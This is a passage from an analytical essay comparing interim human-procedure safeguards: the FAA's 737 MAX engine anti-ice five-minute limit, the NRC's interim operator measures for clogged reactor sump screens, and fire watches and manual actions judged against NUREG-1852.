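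It does contain a short passage on compliance, which covers only legal duties. Pilots must obey the manual's limitations, airlines must give them any changes, and captains must be familiar with those changes. These duties are a good reason to think that pilots will try to comply, but they are no basis for estimating how often a pilot will forget. The FAA required no training or monitoring. The FAA estimated the cost at one hour of work per aircraft, or $34,170 for the 402 aircraft on the US register.

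The FAA called the directive an "interim action" and said it "might consider additional rulemaking" once Boeing's modification was available, almost the same words it had used for MCAS. As it had then, the agency set no end date and did not say what finding would lead it to ground the fleet.

### Remembering without a reminder

To comply, a pilot must notice that the aircraft has left icing conditions, judge that there are none just ahead, and turn the system off. No alert prompts any of this. A copy of an airline's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes a valve light that stays dimly lit while the system is on, and instructs the crew to turn the system off when they no longer need the heat. The light shows pilots that the heat is on, but it doesn't show whether they are in wet air, where they need the heat, or dry air, where it may be dangerous.

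The MCAS crews had to interpret several alarms at once, whereas here no alarm reminds the pilot to act. Five minutes is ample time to flip a switch, but a busy pilot may forget to do it and not notice that the time has run out. Britain's HSE believes that training cannot eliminate this kind of error, a lapse in a familiar task.

Pilots can also make the opposite mistake and leave the system off when they need it. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, described flying in and out of the tops of clouds and wondered whether crews should keep switching the system on and off. A distracted crew might re-enter cloud with it off, and the engine could then ingest the built-up ice when they next turned on the heat. The word "anticipated" lets crews leave the heat on between clouds, but it also makes it harder to tell when they have broken the rule.

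Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, stuck a yellow note above a cockpit display to remind himself to turn off the anti-ice after five minutes. He sent The Air Current a photograph of it. "Easy to get distracted with other duties and miss turning off," he said.

The note is weaker evidence than it looks. Pilots use such reminders for many tasks, and the FAA's own safety programme has recommended them. Brewer (2016), in *Place a brightly colored sticky note reminder on the instrument panel*, suggests one for pilots who might forget to contact a control tower before landing. Tajer is also a persistent critic of Boeing. His note shows that an experienced captain who knew about the hazard did not want to rely on his memory alone, and that the aircraft gave him nothing better, but not how often pilots forget or whether the note helps. Pilots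 may stop noticing a note that is there on every flight.

More useful evidence came from a major US airline that was monitoring whether its crews turned engine anti-ice off within five minutes in dry air. A senior safety official told The Air Current that compliance had been "mixed" because pilots could be occupied with other tasks. The official was anonymous, and the report gives no percentage from which to estimate a failure rate. Still, it suggests that crews did not reliably follow the limit in normal service, and the FAA had no comparable evidence of crew performance for MCAS.

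### Boeing's request for the MAX 7

In November 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to let it certify a new model, the MAX 7, with the same fault and the same procedure. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) describes a request for an exemption through 31 May 2026 while Boeing developed a fix. The exemption would apply to rules on structural durability and strength and on the consequences of system failures.

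Boeing argued that an engine inlet break-up was "extremely improbable". It cited its own quantitative risk assessment and more than 6.5 million flight hours in which no parts had come off because of overheating. It also claimed that a break-up would require several independent system failures under specific conditions. Joe Jacobsen, another retired FAA engineer, replied that a pilot forgetting the switch is "all it takes". He and Dostert both advised the Foundation for Aviation Safety, which was founded by a former Boeing manager and opposed the request.

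The dispute is partly about whether a crew forgetting to turn off the engine anti-ice counts as a failure. If it does, that one lapse is enough to overheat the inlet in the rare conditions that allow damage. An engineer who assumes the crew will always turn it off would conclude that something else has to go wrong first. Counting the lapse as a failure seems right for a system with no alert, even if lapses rarely end in disaster.

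Tajer's union objected to exemptions that "depend on human memory". Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, similarly called the arrangement "a single point of failure subject to human error" in a letter to the FAA. She also warned that an exemption would weaken Boeing's incentive to finish the fix (Duckworth, 2024).

By then a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and Boeing's customers and suppliers thought the request was politically hopeless. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, met Duckworth on 24 January 2024, the date of her letter, and later said the meeting had persuaded him to drop the request. Boeing withdrew it on 29 January, before the FAA had ruled, so the FAA never had to decide publicly whether pilots' memory was an acceptable safeguard on a new model.

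### Why one model waited while the others flew

The MAX 8 and MAX 9 kept flying on the manual procedure. The MAX 7 had the same inlet and heater, but different rules applied to it because it was not yet certified. A manufacturer must show that a new model meets the certification standards before it can carry passengers, and an exemption would have approved the MAX 7 with what Aviation Daily's *Boeing Pulls 737-7 Exemption Request, Further Delaying Certification* called a "known noncompliance". When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, it can order whatever it thinks will address the danger, including a change to the manual.

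Cox supported both outcomes. He would not have grounded the existing fleet, though he called it "a bit of a tough call". He thought the restriction was probably the best available compromise, and he would also have refused the exemption. It is reasonable to accept more risk when avoiding it would do more harm, and grounding hundreds of aircraft disrupts many passengers, whereas delaying a new model mostly hurts the manufacturer and the airlines waiting for it.

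That argument is weaker for MAX 8s and 9s that Boeing had not yet built. Regulators let production continue, according to Catchpole's Reuters article *Boeing est sur le point d'obtenir l'autorisation pour la solution antigivrage* (2026). A new MAX 8 could enter service with the old heater because the FAA had certified the model years earlier. The interim directive covered 402 US aircraft in 2023 and roughly twice as many by August 2026, when there were 823 MAX aircraft in the United States and about 2,300 worldwide, by a consultancy's count in The National's *FAA orders inspections of more than 470 Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026).

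Blocking the MAX 7 probably helped get the problem fixed. Boeing could not sell the MAX 7 or MAX 10 without a modification, and after withdrawing the request it assigned a dedicated team with growing resources to design one. It said in January 2024 that the work would take a year, while its internal estimates ranged from nine to 18 months. FlightGlobal reported that engineers were still evaluating options in July 2025. The Air Current reported that formal flight trials had begun in April 2026.

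The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, 30 months after Boeing withdrew its request for an exemption. The FAA (2026) had required a redesigned anti-ice system, which is an engineering control because it prevents the inlet from overheating even when a pilot forgets the five-minute limit. The exemption would have expired two months before certification, so Boeing would presumably have had to ask for more time.

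### The wait for the retrofit

Boeing originally planned to have a fix ready for the existing fleet by the end of May 2026. In July 2026 it was still describing the retrofit as future work. In both *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) and *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), Boeing promises to introduce the new system in production of all MAX models and retrofit it across the fleet, but it gives no completion date in either.

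Catchpole reports that mechanics can do most of the work in one maintenance shift, but installing the new wiring is more intrusive. Boeing was discussing a schedule with regulators that would let airlines do the job during heavy maintenance, when the aircraft are in the hangar anyway. That would save money, but some crews would have to rely on memory for longer. Airlines have until October 2029 to install the separate angle-of-attack changes. AVweb's account of the rules that accompanied the MAX 10's certification lists no such deadline for the anti-ice changes.

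Catchpole dates the discovery of the problem to 2021, whereas the FAA's directive refers to a report received in June 2023, so there is some doubt about when the wait began. If the earlier date is right, pilots flew for about two years without the warning.

### Does a clean record show that the procedure works?

No report through October 2026 describes an inlet breaking up in service from this cause, but the explicit assurances are older. The FAA said in August 2023 that it had no reports of such failures, and Boeing made a similar claim that November. FlightGlobal was still citing the FAA's 2023 statement in July 2025.

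Boeing's 6.5 million flight hours without a break-up are too few to establish that one is extremely improbable, which in aircraft certification conventionally means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With 95% confidence, they show only that the rate is below about one in 2.2 million hours, an upper bound some 460 times the conventional limit. Boeing's risk assessment may have supplied the missing evidence.

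Most of those hours also came before the directive, when crews had no warning that leaving the heat on could break the inlet. Tajer said it was "not uncommon" for pilots of other aircraft to leave it on by accident, and MAX pilots presumably did so too. The inlets survived anyway, perhaps because the dangerous conditions are so rare or because the structure is stronger than its design limit suggests, neither of which has anything to do with the procedure.

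The record since 2023 is more relevant, but it is still weak evidence. Suppose that across the fleet, 10 flights a year enter the dangerous conditions and depend on a pilot to turn off the heat, and that 1 in 20 overheated inlets breaks up. These figures are invented. In the table, each lapse overheats one inlet.

| Crews who forget | Overheated inlets in three years | Break-ups in three years | Chance of no break-up |
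|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 74% |

Three years without a break-up would be likely even if a fifth of crews forgot. Inspectors looking for heat damage would learn much more. If the damage is visible, they would have a 74% chance of finding no overheated inlets at the lower failure rate, but less than a 1% chance at the higher one. Boeing said in January 2024 that inspections of aircraft in service were under way, but the article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review gives no results.

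Airlines could also measure how often crews left engine anti-ice on too long. MAX crews turn the system off on ordinary flights, whereas MCAS failures were so rare that the FAA would have needed simulators to find out how crews responded. At least one airline was already checking how promptly crews turned off the anti-ice. The FAA could have required every US operator to do the same and report the results, then set a failure rate above which the procedure alone would no longer be acceptable.

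## Blocked cooling-water sumps at nuclear plants

In June 2003 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned the owners of 69 reactors that debris from a pipe break could block their emergency cooling. It let the reactors keep running while the owners investigated, and the first interim measure it suggested was operator training. A study finished four months before the warning had split the operators' task into steps and estimated how often they would fail at each. The NRC therefore had more information about operator error than the FAA, which had only assumed a crew failure rate for MCAS and gave no failure rate in its anti-ice directive.

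### How insulation can starve the pumps

A pressurized-water reactor keeps the water around its fuel at about 2,200 pounds per square inch so that the water doesn't boil. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes violently and the fuel starts to overheat. Even after the reactor shuts down, the fuel gives off enough heat to damage itself, so emergency pumps inject water from a storage tank that typically holds 250,000 to 450,000 gallons. This water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the nuclear reaction stopped.

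Operators cannot add water from outside indefinitely, because it would eventually submerge electrical equipment and put a dangerous load on the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. When the supply tank runs low, they switch the pumps to the sump, a pit in the containment floor where the spilled water has collected. The pumps then send the same water through the reactor repeatedly, which engineers call recirculation.

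A screen over the sump keeps debris out of the pumps. It can clog as follows:

1. The jet from the broken pipe tears insulation and paint off nearby surfaces.
2. Escaping water and the containment's overhead sprays wash some of this debris down to the floor.
3. When the pumps start drawing from the sump, the debris settles on the screen as a mat. Fibres in the mat trap finer particles, and the combination can obstruct the flow far more than the same amount of either material alone.
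4. The pressure at the pump inlets falls below what the pumps need, so they deliver less water and may eventually fail.

The NRC studied the risk of debris blocking sump screens between 1979 and 1985 and decided not to make existing plants change their screens. Most plants were licensed on the assumption that debris would cover half the screen, whatever the plant's insulation or layout. The agency recommended replacing that assumption with a plant-specific analysis, but only for future modifications.

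In 1992 a valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck, a Swedish plant, and mineral wool plugged two strainers (screens on the pump intakes). Operators had to shut down the spray pumps and clear the strainers by flushing them backwards. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in 1995, operators saw a pump's flow and motor current fluctuate, which the owner later traced to a thin mat of fibre and sludge. Crews could therefore see signs of clogging in both events, but neither involved a large pipe break, and both plants were boiling-water reactors rather than pressurized-water reactors.

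Owners of American boiling-water reactors fixed their strainers over the following years. The research behind those fixes raised doubts about pressurized-water reactors, which the NRC took up in 1996 as Generic Safety Issue 191. In *GSI-191*, a report for the NRC, Darby, Thomas and colleagues (2002) estimated that sump blockage could raise the total risk of core damage at many plants tenfold or more. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio then declared its sump inoperable after finding too much potential debris and a six-inch-long gap in the screen. In May 2003 it reported that it had also declared the high-pressure pumps inoperable because debris could damage them from the inside.

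### The NRC's list of interim measures

In Bulletin 2003-01, the NRC (2003) gave owners 60 days either to confirm that they had analysed the debris problem and that their plants complied with the rules, or to describe interim measures to reduce the risk until they had finished an analysis. The bulletin listed six examples of such measures, and owners who chose interim measures had to justify leaving any of the six out.

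| Interim measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Train operators to recognise clogging and respond to it | Behaviour only |
| Rewrite procedures to delay the switch to the sump, for example by turning off pumps that are not needed | Behaviour only |
| Make sure other water is available to refill the tank | Mostly behaviour, since operators still have to line up the valves and pumps |
| Clean the containment more aggressively and control loose material | Staff behaviour before an accident, which leaves less debris in the plant |
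| Keep drainage paths in the containment clear | The plant's condition |
| Make sure the sump screen has no harmful gaps | The plant itself, where the screen needs repair |

The measures that change the plant are useful but limited. Cleaning removes dirt and stray material but not the pipe insulation, which a jet from a broken pipe can tear off. Closing a gap keeps debris out of the pumps but doesn't make the screen harder to clog. None of the listed measures called for a larger screen or different insulation. If a break produced enough debris to cover the screen, the plant would depend on its operators.

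Delaying the switch to the sump is a better safeguard than the table suggests. It also depends on people following a procedure, but it makes the tank last longer, which gives them more time to find other water before they need the sump.

### How often operators would fail

Kern and Thomas (2003) estimated how much operators could reduce core-damage frequency, the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The NRC sponsored their study, *The Impact of Recovery From Debris-Induced Loss of ECCS Recirculation*, and Los Alamos National Laboratory published it.

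Operators had two possible ways to recover from a clogged screen. They could reduce the flow through it by turning off sprays and spare pumps or partly closing valves, which might restore enough pressure for the remaining pumps. If that failed, they could go back to injecting water from the tank by stopping the pumps, closing the sump valves, reopening the tank valves and restarting the pumps. Someone also had to refill the tank, either from the spent-fuel pool or by mixing boric acid with clean water.

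The time operators have to diagnose the problem depends on the size of the break. For a large break, more than six inches across, they have about ten minutes.

| Estimated chance, once the sump has clogged | Large break | Medium break | Small break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnose | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Operators fail to recognise the clogging | 27% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Operators fail to restore flow through the sump | 30% | 30% | 6% |
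| Starved pumps fail to keep working | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Recirculation fails | 46% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Return to the tank also fails | 87% | 37% | 4.5% |
| Core damage | 40% | 6% | 0.1% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. For a large break, the probabilities of the two operator errors add up to 57%. The errors matter only if the starved pumps would otherwise fail, so multiplying by 80% gives the 46% chance that recirculation fails. Multiplying that by 87% gives a 40% chance of core damage.

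Most of these human error probabilities come from a general method for nuclear control rooms, published in 1987. In its tables, the chance of failing to diagnose a problem falls tenfold between 10 and 20 minutes, and tenfold again between 20 and 30. A crew that has the right diagnosis may still fail to act on it. Under extreme stress, an action that requires doing several tasks at once fails 40% of the time, and a second person checking the work catches only about a fifth of those errors.

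The same tables list a 100% chance of failure when operators have no procedure to follow. Kern and Thomas also wrote that returning to the tank would require suitable procedures and training. The 40% in the table is therefore roughly the chance of failure after a plant has prepared its crews. More classroom training would do little to help them meet a ten-minute limit.

The estimates are rough. Kern and Thomas got the 87% by adding three failure probabilities of about 30% each. If the failures are independent, the correct combination is about 64%. But they also gave a crew that had missed the clogging a fresh chance to realise that it should return to the tank. This makes their estimate of failure lower than it should be, because a crew that has misread the situation once is quite likely to go on misreading it.

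Plants had also published less optimistic figures for refilling the tank. Palo Verde in Arizona estimated a 30% chance that its operators would fail to do this after a small break, because its procedures covered checking the level but not what to do if it was low. Comanche Peak in Texas put the figure at 10%, even though it assumed operators would know about the problem for many hours. Kern and Thomas used 3% or 4% for each refilling method after a small break. Better procedures might explain the difference, but nobody had shown this by testing crews.

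The pumps were another large uncertainty. There was reportedly some evidence that starved pumps could keep running, but the 80%, 50% and 40% figures are engineering judgement. Kern and Thomas had no data on how often pumps would restart after taking in debris, so they used ordinary failure rates and warned that these might be far too low. Even if a crew did everything right, the pumps might no longer work, and the owner of Davis-Besse had reason to fear this.

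### Why the same study gives 19 and 2

Kern and Thomas calculated the overall risk with two sets of pipe-break frequencies. In the traditional set, large breaks are fairly common by nuclear standards. The other set is based on "leak before break", the assumption that a big pipe will usually leak detectably before it bursts, so operators can shut the reactor down in time. Its frequencies for large breaks are more than 100 times lower.

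| Core-damage frequency, as a multiple of the frequency without debris | Traditional | Leak before break |
|---|---|---|
| Debris, no recovery | 140 | 45 |
| Debris, some starved pumps keep working, operators do nothing | about 76 | about 20 |
| Debris, with operator recovery | 19 | 2 |

The middle row is calculated from the study's figures and does not appear in the study itself. It separates the operators' effect from what the pumps might do unaided. In the traditional case, the pumps account for the fall from 140 to about 76, and the operators account for the rest of the reduction. The operators cut the risk to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be in that case, and to about a twelfth with leak before break.

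Operators appear more effective in the leak-before-break case because they face easier accidents. A back-calculation from the published results shows that about 28% of blocked sumps would follow a large break under the traditional frequencies, compared with about 2% under leak before break. Most of the others in the leak-before-break case would follow small breaks, where the crew has half an hour to diagnose the problem and almost always recovers.

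The multiples also start from different baselines. With the traditional frequencies, a reactor without debris problems would suffer core damage about once in 95,000 years, and one with debris and operator recovery about once in 5,000 years. With leak before break, those figures become about once in 315,000 years and once in 200,000 years. An official who accepted the leak-before-break figures could reasonably regard training as adequate for several years. Under the traditional frequencies, training helps a lot but leaves a risk that most regulators would want to remove quickly.

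In the bulletin, the NRC reported that suitable measures could reduce the added risk by roughly a factor of ten. That figure is fair, although part of the reduction comes from pumps that might keep running anyway. The agency did not mention that the remaining risk could still be 19 times what it would be without debris. Kern and Thomas had concluded that the possible increase was significant enough to justify analyzing recovery in detail at each plant.

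In April 2010, industry representatives argued that the plants had resolved the safety problem. They proposed closing the issue by taking credit for leak before break, the high likelihood of detecting a leak before a major rupture. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, the agency's staff found that this credit was not appropriate for sumps. This ruling concerned how plants must demonstrate compliance, so it does not show that the traditional frequencies are correct. But the NRC was unwilling to close the issue based on the reasoning that makes operator recovery look almost sufficient.

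### What the inspectors checked

Every owner responded to the bulletin with interim measures and possible operator actions. According to *NRC Generic Communications on GSI-191*, a set of slides by NRC engineer Lehning, a project manager's review was enough if a plant adopted measures consistent with the bulletin's examples as soon as practical. Other responses went to technical reviewers. Sorting the responses this way helped the NRC handle 69 reactors efficiently, but it gave owners a reason to copy the bulletin's examples rather than work out what their own operators could do.

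Inspectors then visited the plants under Temporary Instruction 2515/153. In the revised version, the NRC (2005) told them to verify that each promised measure was in place or scheduled. They were to interview operators and examine procedures, training records and containment inspection records, where the owner's response covered these. They also had to check whether the owner had looked for site-specific ways to reduce risk. The NRC expected the inspection to take 15 to 40 hours per reactor.

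The inspection went beyond checking attendance sheets, because interviews can reveal whether operators know the signs of clogging. However, inspectors did not have to watch a crew deal with a clogged sump or time its diagnosis, and the instruction set no pass mark for operator performance. The five questions inspectors had to answer in every report all concerned surveys of the containment for debris or preparations for modifying the sump.

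A plant could therefore satisfy the inspectors without any evidence that its crews could act within the ten-minute limit. HSE asks for more in its offshore walk-throughs, as does the NRC in its own criteria for manual actions during fires. American plants train their crews in control-room simulators, so owners could have run seeded tests with a clogged sump. Some may have done so, but the NRC did not require it.

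The instruction did not require physical changes either. Inspectors were to review any modifications an owner had made, but the NRC stated that the bulletin did not call for any before detailed plant evaluations. The NRC finished reviewing the responses in August 2004. It completed the inspections and closed the bulletin in December 2005, when most plants still had to install larger strainers.

### Whether the reactors should have kept running

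The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought the NRC was moving far too slowly. In *Pressurized Water Reactor Containment Sump Failure*, Lochbaum (2003) calculated a 34% chance that one of 68 reactors would suffer core damage before January 2007, when the NRC planned at the time to have fixed the problem. He multiplied the core-damage frequency by the number of reactors and by 3.46 years.

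His figure is actually the expected number of accidents, and the chance of at least one is about 29%. More importantly, he took the frequency from the earlier Los Alamos study, which did not account for operator recovery, although Kern and Thomas had published their estimates six months before. Using their estimates instead gives very different answers for the same reactors and period.

| Chance of core damage at one or more of 68 reactors in 3.46 years | Traditional | Leak before break |
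|---|---|---|
| Debris, no recovery | 29% | 3.3% |
| Debris, with operator recovery | 4.6% | 0.12% |

Lochbaum's headline figure was probably much too high. But even with full credit for operator recovery, the traditional frequencies imply nearly a 5% chance of a serious accident somewhere in the country. The public might find that risk hard to accept from a known defect, particularly if owners could have fixed it sooner.

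Lochbaum argued that plants could fix their sumps quickly, and cited Davis-Besse as an example. The problem there was identified in September 2002, and within a year the plant's owner had installed a screen with 25 times the surface area of the old one and removed much of the potential debris. The example is less conclusive than he claimed, because Davis-Besse was already in a long shutdown over corrosion of its reactor vessel head, which gave workers access to the containment that they would not have had at an operating plant. It still shows that an owner willing to keep a plant shut could have installed a bigger screen within about a year.

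He also accused the NRC of putting the industry's finances ahead of public health, pointing out that it approved licence changes much faster than it resolved this defect. Some of the delay had technical causes, however. The NRC acknowledged in *Proposed Generic Communication; Potential Impact of Debris Blockage on Emergency Recirculation* (2004) that owners had no accepted method for the necessary analysis when it issued the bulletin. An owner who rushed to install a new screen might have found later that it was still too small.

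The NRC's *Resolution Schedule* said that the available information justified continued operation until each plant had finished its evaluation. It described the interim measures as "additional assurance" and said the NRC would act immediately at any plant where its reviews revealed unsafe conditions. It gave no risk figure or level of operator performance that would trigger a shutdown.

The NRC also used the interim training and procedures to justify a longer wait for the permanent work, though it had not measured how well operators performed. When it proposed a schedule for that work, it argued that the deadlines were appropriate because owners had responded to the bulletin and would use compensatory measures where necessary.

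No American reactor suffered core damage while plants waited for engineering controls, but that is weak evidence that the training worked. Lochbaum calculated about a 71% chance of no accident even without giving operators any credit.

### Larger strainers and a much later closure

The NRC followed the bulletin in September 2004 with Generic Letter 2004-02, which told owners to analyse their sumps and make any necessary changes. According to a letter from Point Beach Nuclear Plant in Wisconsin, the NRC wanted all actions complete by 31 December 2007, and owners who would miss that date had to justify the delay. The FAA set no comparable deadline in its interim orders for MCAS or engine anti-ice.

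By September 2005, owners had committed to modify the strainers at all but three plants, where they had already done so within the previous five years. The NRC finished inspecting the plant changes in June 2008, so most of the larger strainers were probably in place by then. The NRC's *PWR Sump Performance* confirms that every owner significantly enlarged its strainers. Some also replaced fibrous insulation with reflective metal, whose debris is less likely to reach the strainer or block it.

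A larger strainer is an engineering control. It spreads debris over a greater area, so the debris obstructs the flow less, and it works without anyone having to recognise a problem. The plants therefore relied heavily on operators to manage the original hazard of small screens during the first five years or so after the bulletin.

Proving that the new strainers were big enough took much longer. Owners could not fill a real containment with debris, so they tested models and had to show that the models behaved like the plant. Tests completed in 2005 showed that chemicals in the sump water could form solids and add to the blockage. Debris fine enough to pass through the screen might also collect around the fuel. In March 2010 the NRC rejected tests that some owners had used to argue that a break would produce less debris, and the industry had to run new tests.

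In December 2012 the NRC's commissioners approved several ways to finish the work. Plants with little fibrous insulation could show that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). Others could take more time for testing or a risk analysis if they added measures to limit the danger in the meantime. These plants were in effect starting a second interim period, but with much larger strainers in front of their pumps than in the first.

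The NRC closed the generic issue in July 2019, after its reactor office concluded that all affected owners had done enough to prevent blockage by installing larger strainers. That was sixteen years after the bulletin and about eleven years after the agency finished inspecting the plant changes. Some reactors had shut permanently by then. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska stopped operating in October 2016, and the NRC told its owner it no longer had to act on the 2004 letter.

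## Manual actions and fire watches in place of fire barriers

While the NRC waited for plants to install larger sump strainers, it was also learning how many plants relied on people for fire protection. Its rules called for distance, walls or fire-resistant wrapping between important electrical cables. Some plants instead had staff patrol for fires, or planned to send operators out of the control room to work valves and pumps by hand. These arrangements often lasted for years. They led the NRC to set out in detail what a plant should prove before relying on an operator, which neither the FAA's directives nor the NRC's own sump bulletin had done.

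### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The fire impaired the reactor's cooling systems, and operators could not monitor the reactor normally.

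Nuclear plants have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called redundant trains, so that the reactor can still shut down safely if one set fails. At Browns Ferry the cables for the duplicate sets ran too close together, and a single fire damaged both. In 1980 the NRC responded with a set of fire rules known as Appendix R. Where both trains share a fire area, the plant must protect one of them in one of three ways:

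- a fire barrier that lasts three hours
- at least 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers
- a fire barrier that lasts one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression

These are all engineering controls. Appendix R applies directly to reactors that were operating before 1979, and newer reactors have similar conditions in their licences. A plant that cannot meet the separation rule may provide another way to shut down the reactor, or ask the NRC for an exemption. The NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions from its fire rules by 2001.

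### Thermo-Lag and the fire watches

Many plants met the rule by wrapping cables in Thermo-Lag, a material that had passed its manufacturer's fire tests. In the late 1980s it began to fail other tests, lasting less than the one or three hours plants had counted on. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and the plants had accepted test results that later proved false.

The NRC asked plants to take interim measures while they worked out a permanent fix, and most chose fire watches. A fire watch is a team of employees who look for signs of fire, either from one place or on patrol. Plants can start one without prior NRC approval, which makes it a convenient response when a barrier suddenly comes into doubt.

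A barrier keeps the cables working while a fire burns, whereas a fire watch only helps people find the fire sooner. If a patrol passes once an hour and the room has no working detector, a fire will burn for half an hour on average before anyone sees it. Someone then has to put it out before it reaches the second set of cables. A continuous watch avoids most of that delay, but people's attention fades when they watch a room where nothing happens. NRC inspectors reported that some plants relied too heavily on hourly patrols when they should have been making repairs.

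Replacing Thermo-Lag did not always end the problem, because other wraps were also suspect. In 1993 the NRC ran small-scale tests of several materials, and about a third of the assemblies performed unacceptably. The agency called the results for one common wrap, Hemyc, inconclusive, although its inspector general later said it had failed. The NRC began larger tests in 2001, and Hemyc did not last an hour in them. The agency told plants in 2006 that their Hemyc installations might not comply with their licences, so a plant could have waited 13 years for a clear answer.

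### Sending operators out of the control room

Plants also relied on what the NRC calls operator manual actions, in which operators leave the control room to work equipment by hand. Operators take preventive actions as soon as they confirm a fire, for example by cutting power to a valve so that a short circuit cannot move it. They take reactive actions after something has gone wrong, for example by reopening a valve that the fire caused to close. Reactive actions are harder to rely on because operators first have to notice the problem and work out its cause.

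Appendix R allows manual actions in some cases, such as when a plant uses a separate shutdown system. But it does not list them among the ways to protect cables when both trains share a fire area. A plant that wanted to rely on manual actions in that situation needed an exemption or, if it was newer, a licence that permitted them.

When the NRC began regular fire inspections in 2000, it found that many plants relied on manual actions it had never approved. Plant officials told GAO that NRC staff had approved some of these actions verbally, and that in other cases the plant had copied an action the NRC had approved for a similar situation. NRC officials said inspectors may have let some of the actions pass because they thought they were safe.

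It is unclear how much of this was a response to Thermo-Lag. NRC and plant officials told GAO that most reactors using manual actions had started in the mid-1990s, after the wrap failed its tests. But according to NUREG-1852, the NRC's October 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, said at a June 2002 meeting that unapproved actions were already common before the mid-1990s. If the trade group was right, many of these actions were never interim measures awaiting a repair.

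Officials at one site said they relied on 584 manual actions, which the NRC had approved under 15 exemptions. Officials at another site, which had two reactors, expected a new method of analysis to let them eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions.

### The rule that the NRC withdrew

The NRC first tried to make manual actions legal where they were safe enough. In November 2003 it published draft criteria, which POGO, a government watchdog group, opposed. In March 2005 the NRC (2005) formally proposed changing Appendix R to let plants use manual actions without an exemption if the actions were feasible and reliable and the area had fire detectors and automatic suppression.

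The suppression requirement would have kept an engineering control in the room, so that sprinklers could limit the fire even if the operator was late. The industry objected that this would be expensive without clearly improving safety. Officials at one reactor estimated the requirement and other rules the NRC was proposing could together cost them up to $12 million. They also expected that many plants would simply ask for exemptions from the suppression requirement.

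The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006 because it concluded that the rule would not achieve its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of exemption requests. It did not decide whether operators were reliable enough. The old requirement remained in force, and in June 2006 the NRC gave plants until March 2009 to modify their equipment or apply for approval of their manual actions.

The agency still needed a consistent way to judge those applications, so it turned the criteria into NUREG-1852. The guide is advice for NRC reviewers and does not bind plants. An action that meets every criterion is still legal only if the plant has the NRC's permission and adequate fire protection overall.

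### The NUREG-1852 criteria

The NRC distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, even if they succeed only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate, which the NRC does not quantify.

The first two criteria concern time. For an action to count as feasible, the plant must show a positive time margin. It runs a drill to measure how long operators need, including the time to collect their equipment, walk to the right place and check that the action worked. For a reactive action, the plant should assume that the fire damages the equipment at the worst possible moment.

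To show that the action is also reliable, the plant must allow extra time for whatever the drill leaves out. Smoke may slow people down, a door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, and the operator may start from the far side of the plant. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they react to a fire.

The other criteria cover the conditions that operators need in order to succeed.

| Criterion | What the plant should show |
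|---|---|
| Access and environment | Operators can reach the equipment, work there and get out again despite heat, radiation, noise, darkness or water on the floor. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant should generally not count on the action. |
| Equipment | The fire will not have disabled the equipment or its power supply. A short circuit can damage a motor-driven valve so badly that nobody can turn it by hand. |
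| Indications | Operators can tell which action they need to take and whether it worked, even if the fire makes some instruments give false readings. |
| Communications | Radios or phones will survive the fire, and people can use them in a noisy area while wearing masks. |
| Portable equipment | Keys, ladders, torches and special tools work and are always in the same known place. |
| Protective equipment | Breathing apparatus and clothing are within reach, operators have practised in them, and the time estimate includes putting them on. |
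| Staffing | Every shift has enough qualified people who will not also be fighting the fire or running the control room. |
| Procedures | Written instructions explain when to act and what to do, and operators do not have to study them at length during a fire. |
| Training | Everyone who might have to act has practised the action and can cope if events depart from the plan. |

Training is only one of the items in this table. An operator who knows the procedure perfectly will still fail if the valve has seized or if the only person on shift who can reach it is fighting the fire.

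The last criterion is a timed demonstration. At least one established crew, chosen at random, must carry out the action as realistically as safety allows, starting with the signs of a fire in the control-room simulator. The plant should not choose only from crews that have just been trained, gather the tools beforehand, or loosen a valve that is normally stiff. It should repeat the demonstration periodically for complex actions.

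The NRC also said what a plant should do if the crew fails. The plant can change the action, for example by using more people or storing tools beside the valve, and try again. If the crew still fails, the plant should use something else, such as a fire barrier.

A single crew is a small sample, though. If 1 crew in 4 would be too slow, a randomly chosen crew would still pass 75% of the time. The NRC relies on the extra time to cover the other crews, so the amount matters a great deal.

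The effort put into justifying a manual action is supposed to match the action's difficulty. A short justification is enough if operators have several hours for a simple action in a part of the plant the fire will not affect. If they have only tens of minutes for a complicated one, the NRC warns that the action may be impossible to justify by these criteria. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation using the guide, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and estimates of how quickly smoke detectors would respond.

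### How much extra time is enough

In a hypothetical plant, a fire will cause serious damage 30 minutes after the alarm unless an operator opens a valve by hand. A crew does this in 20 minutes in a drill, so the action is feasible, with a time margin of 10 minutes.

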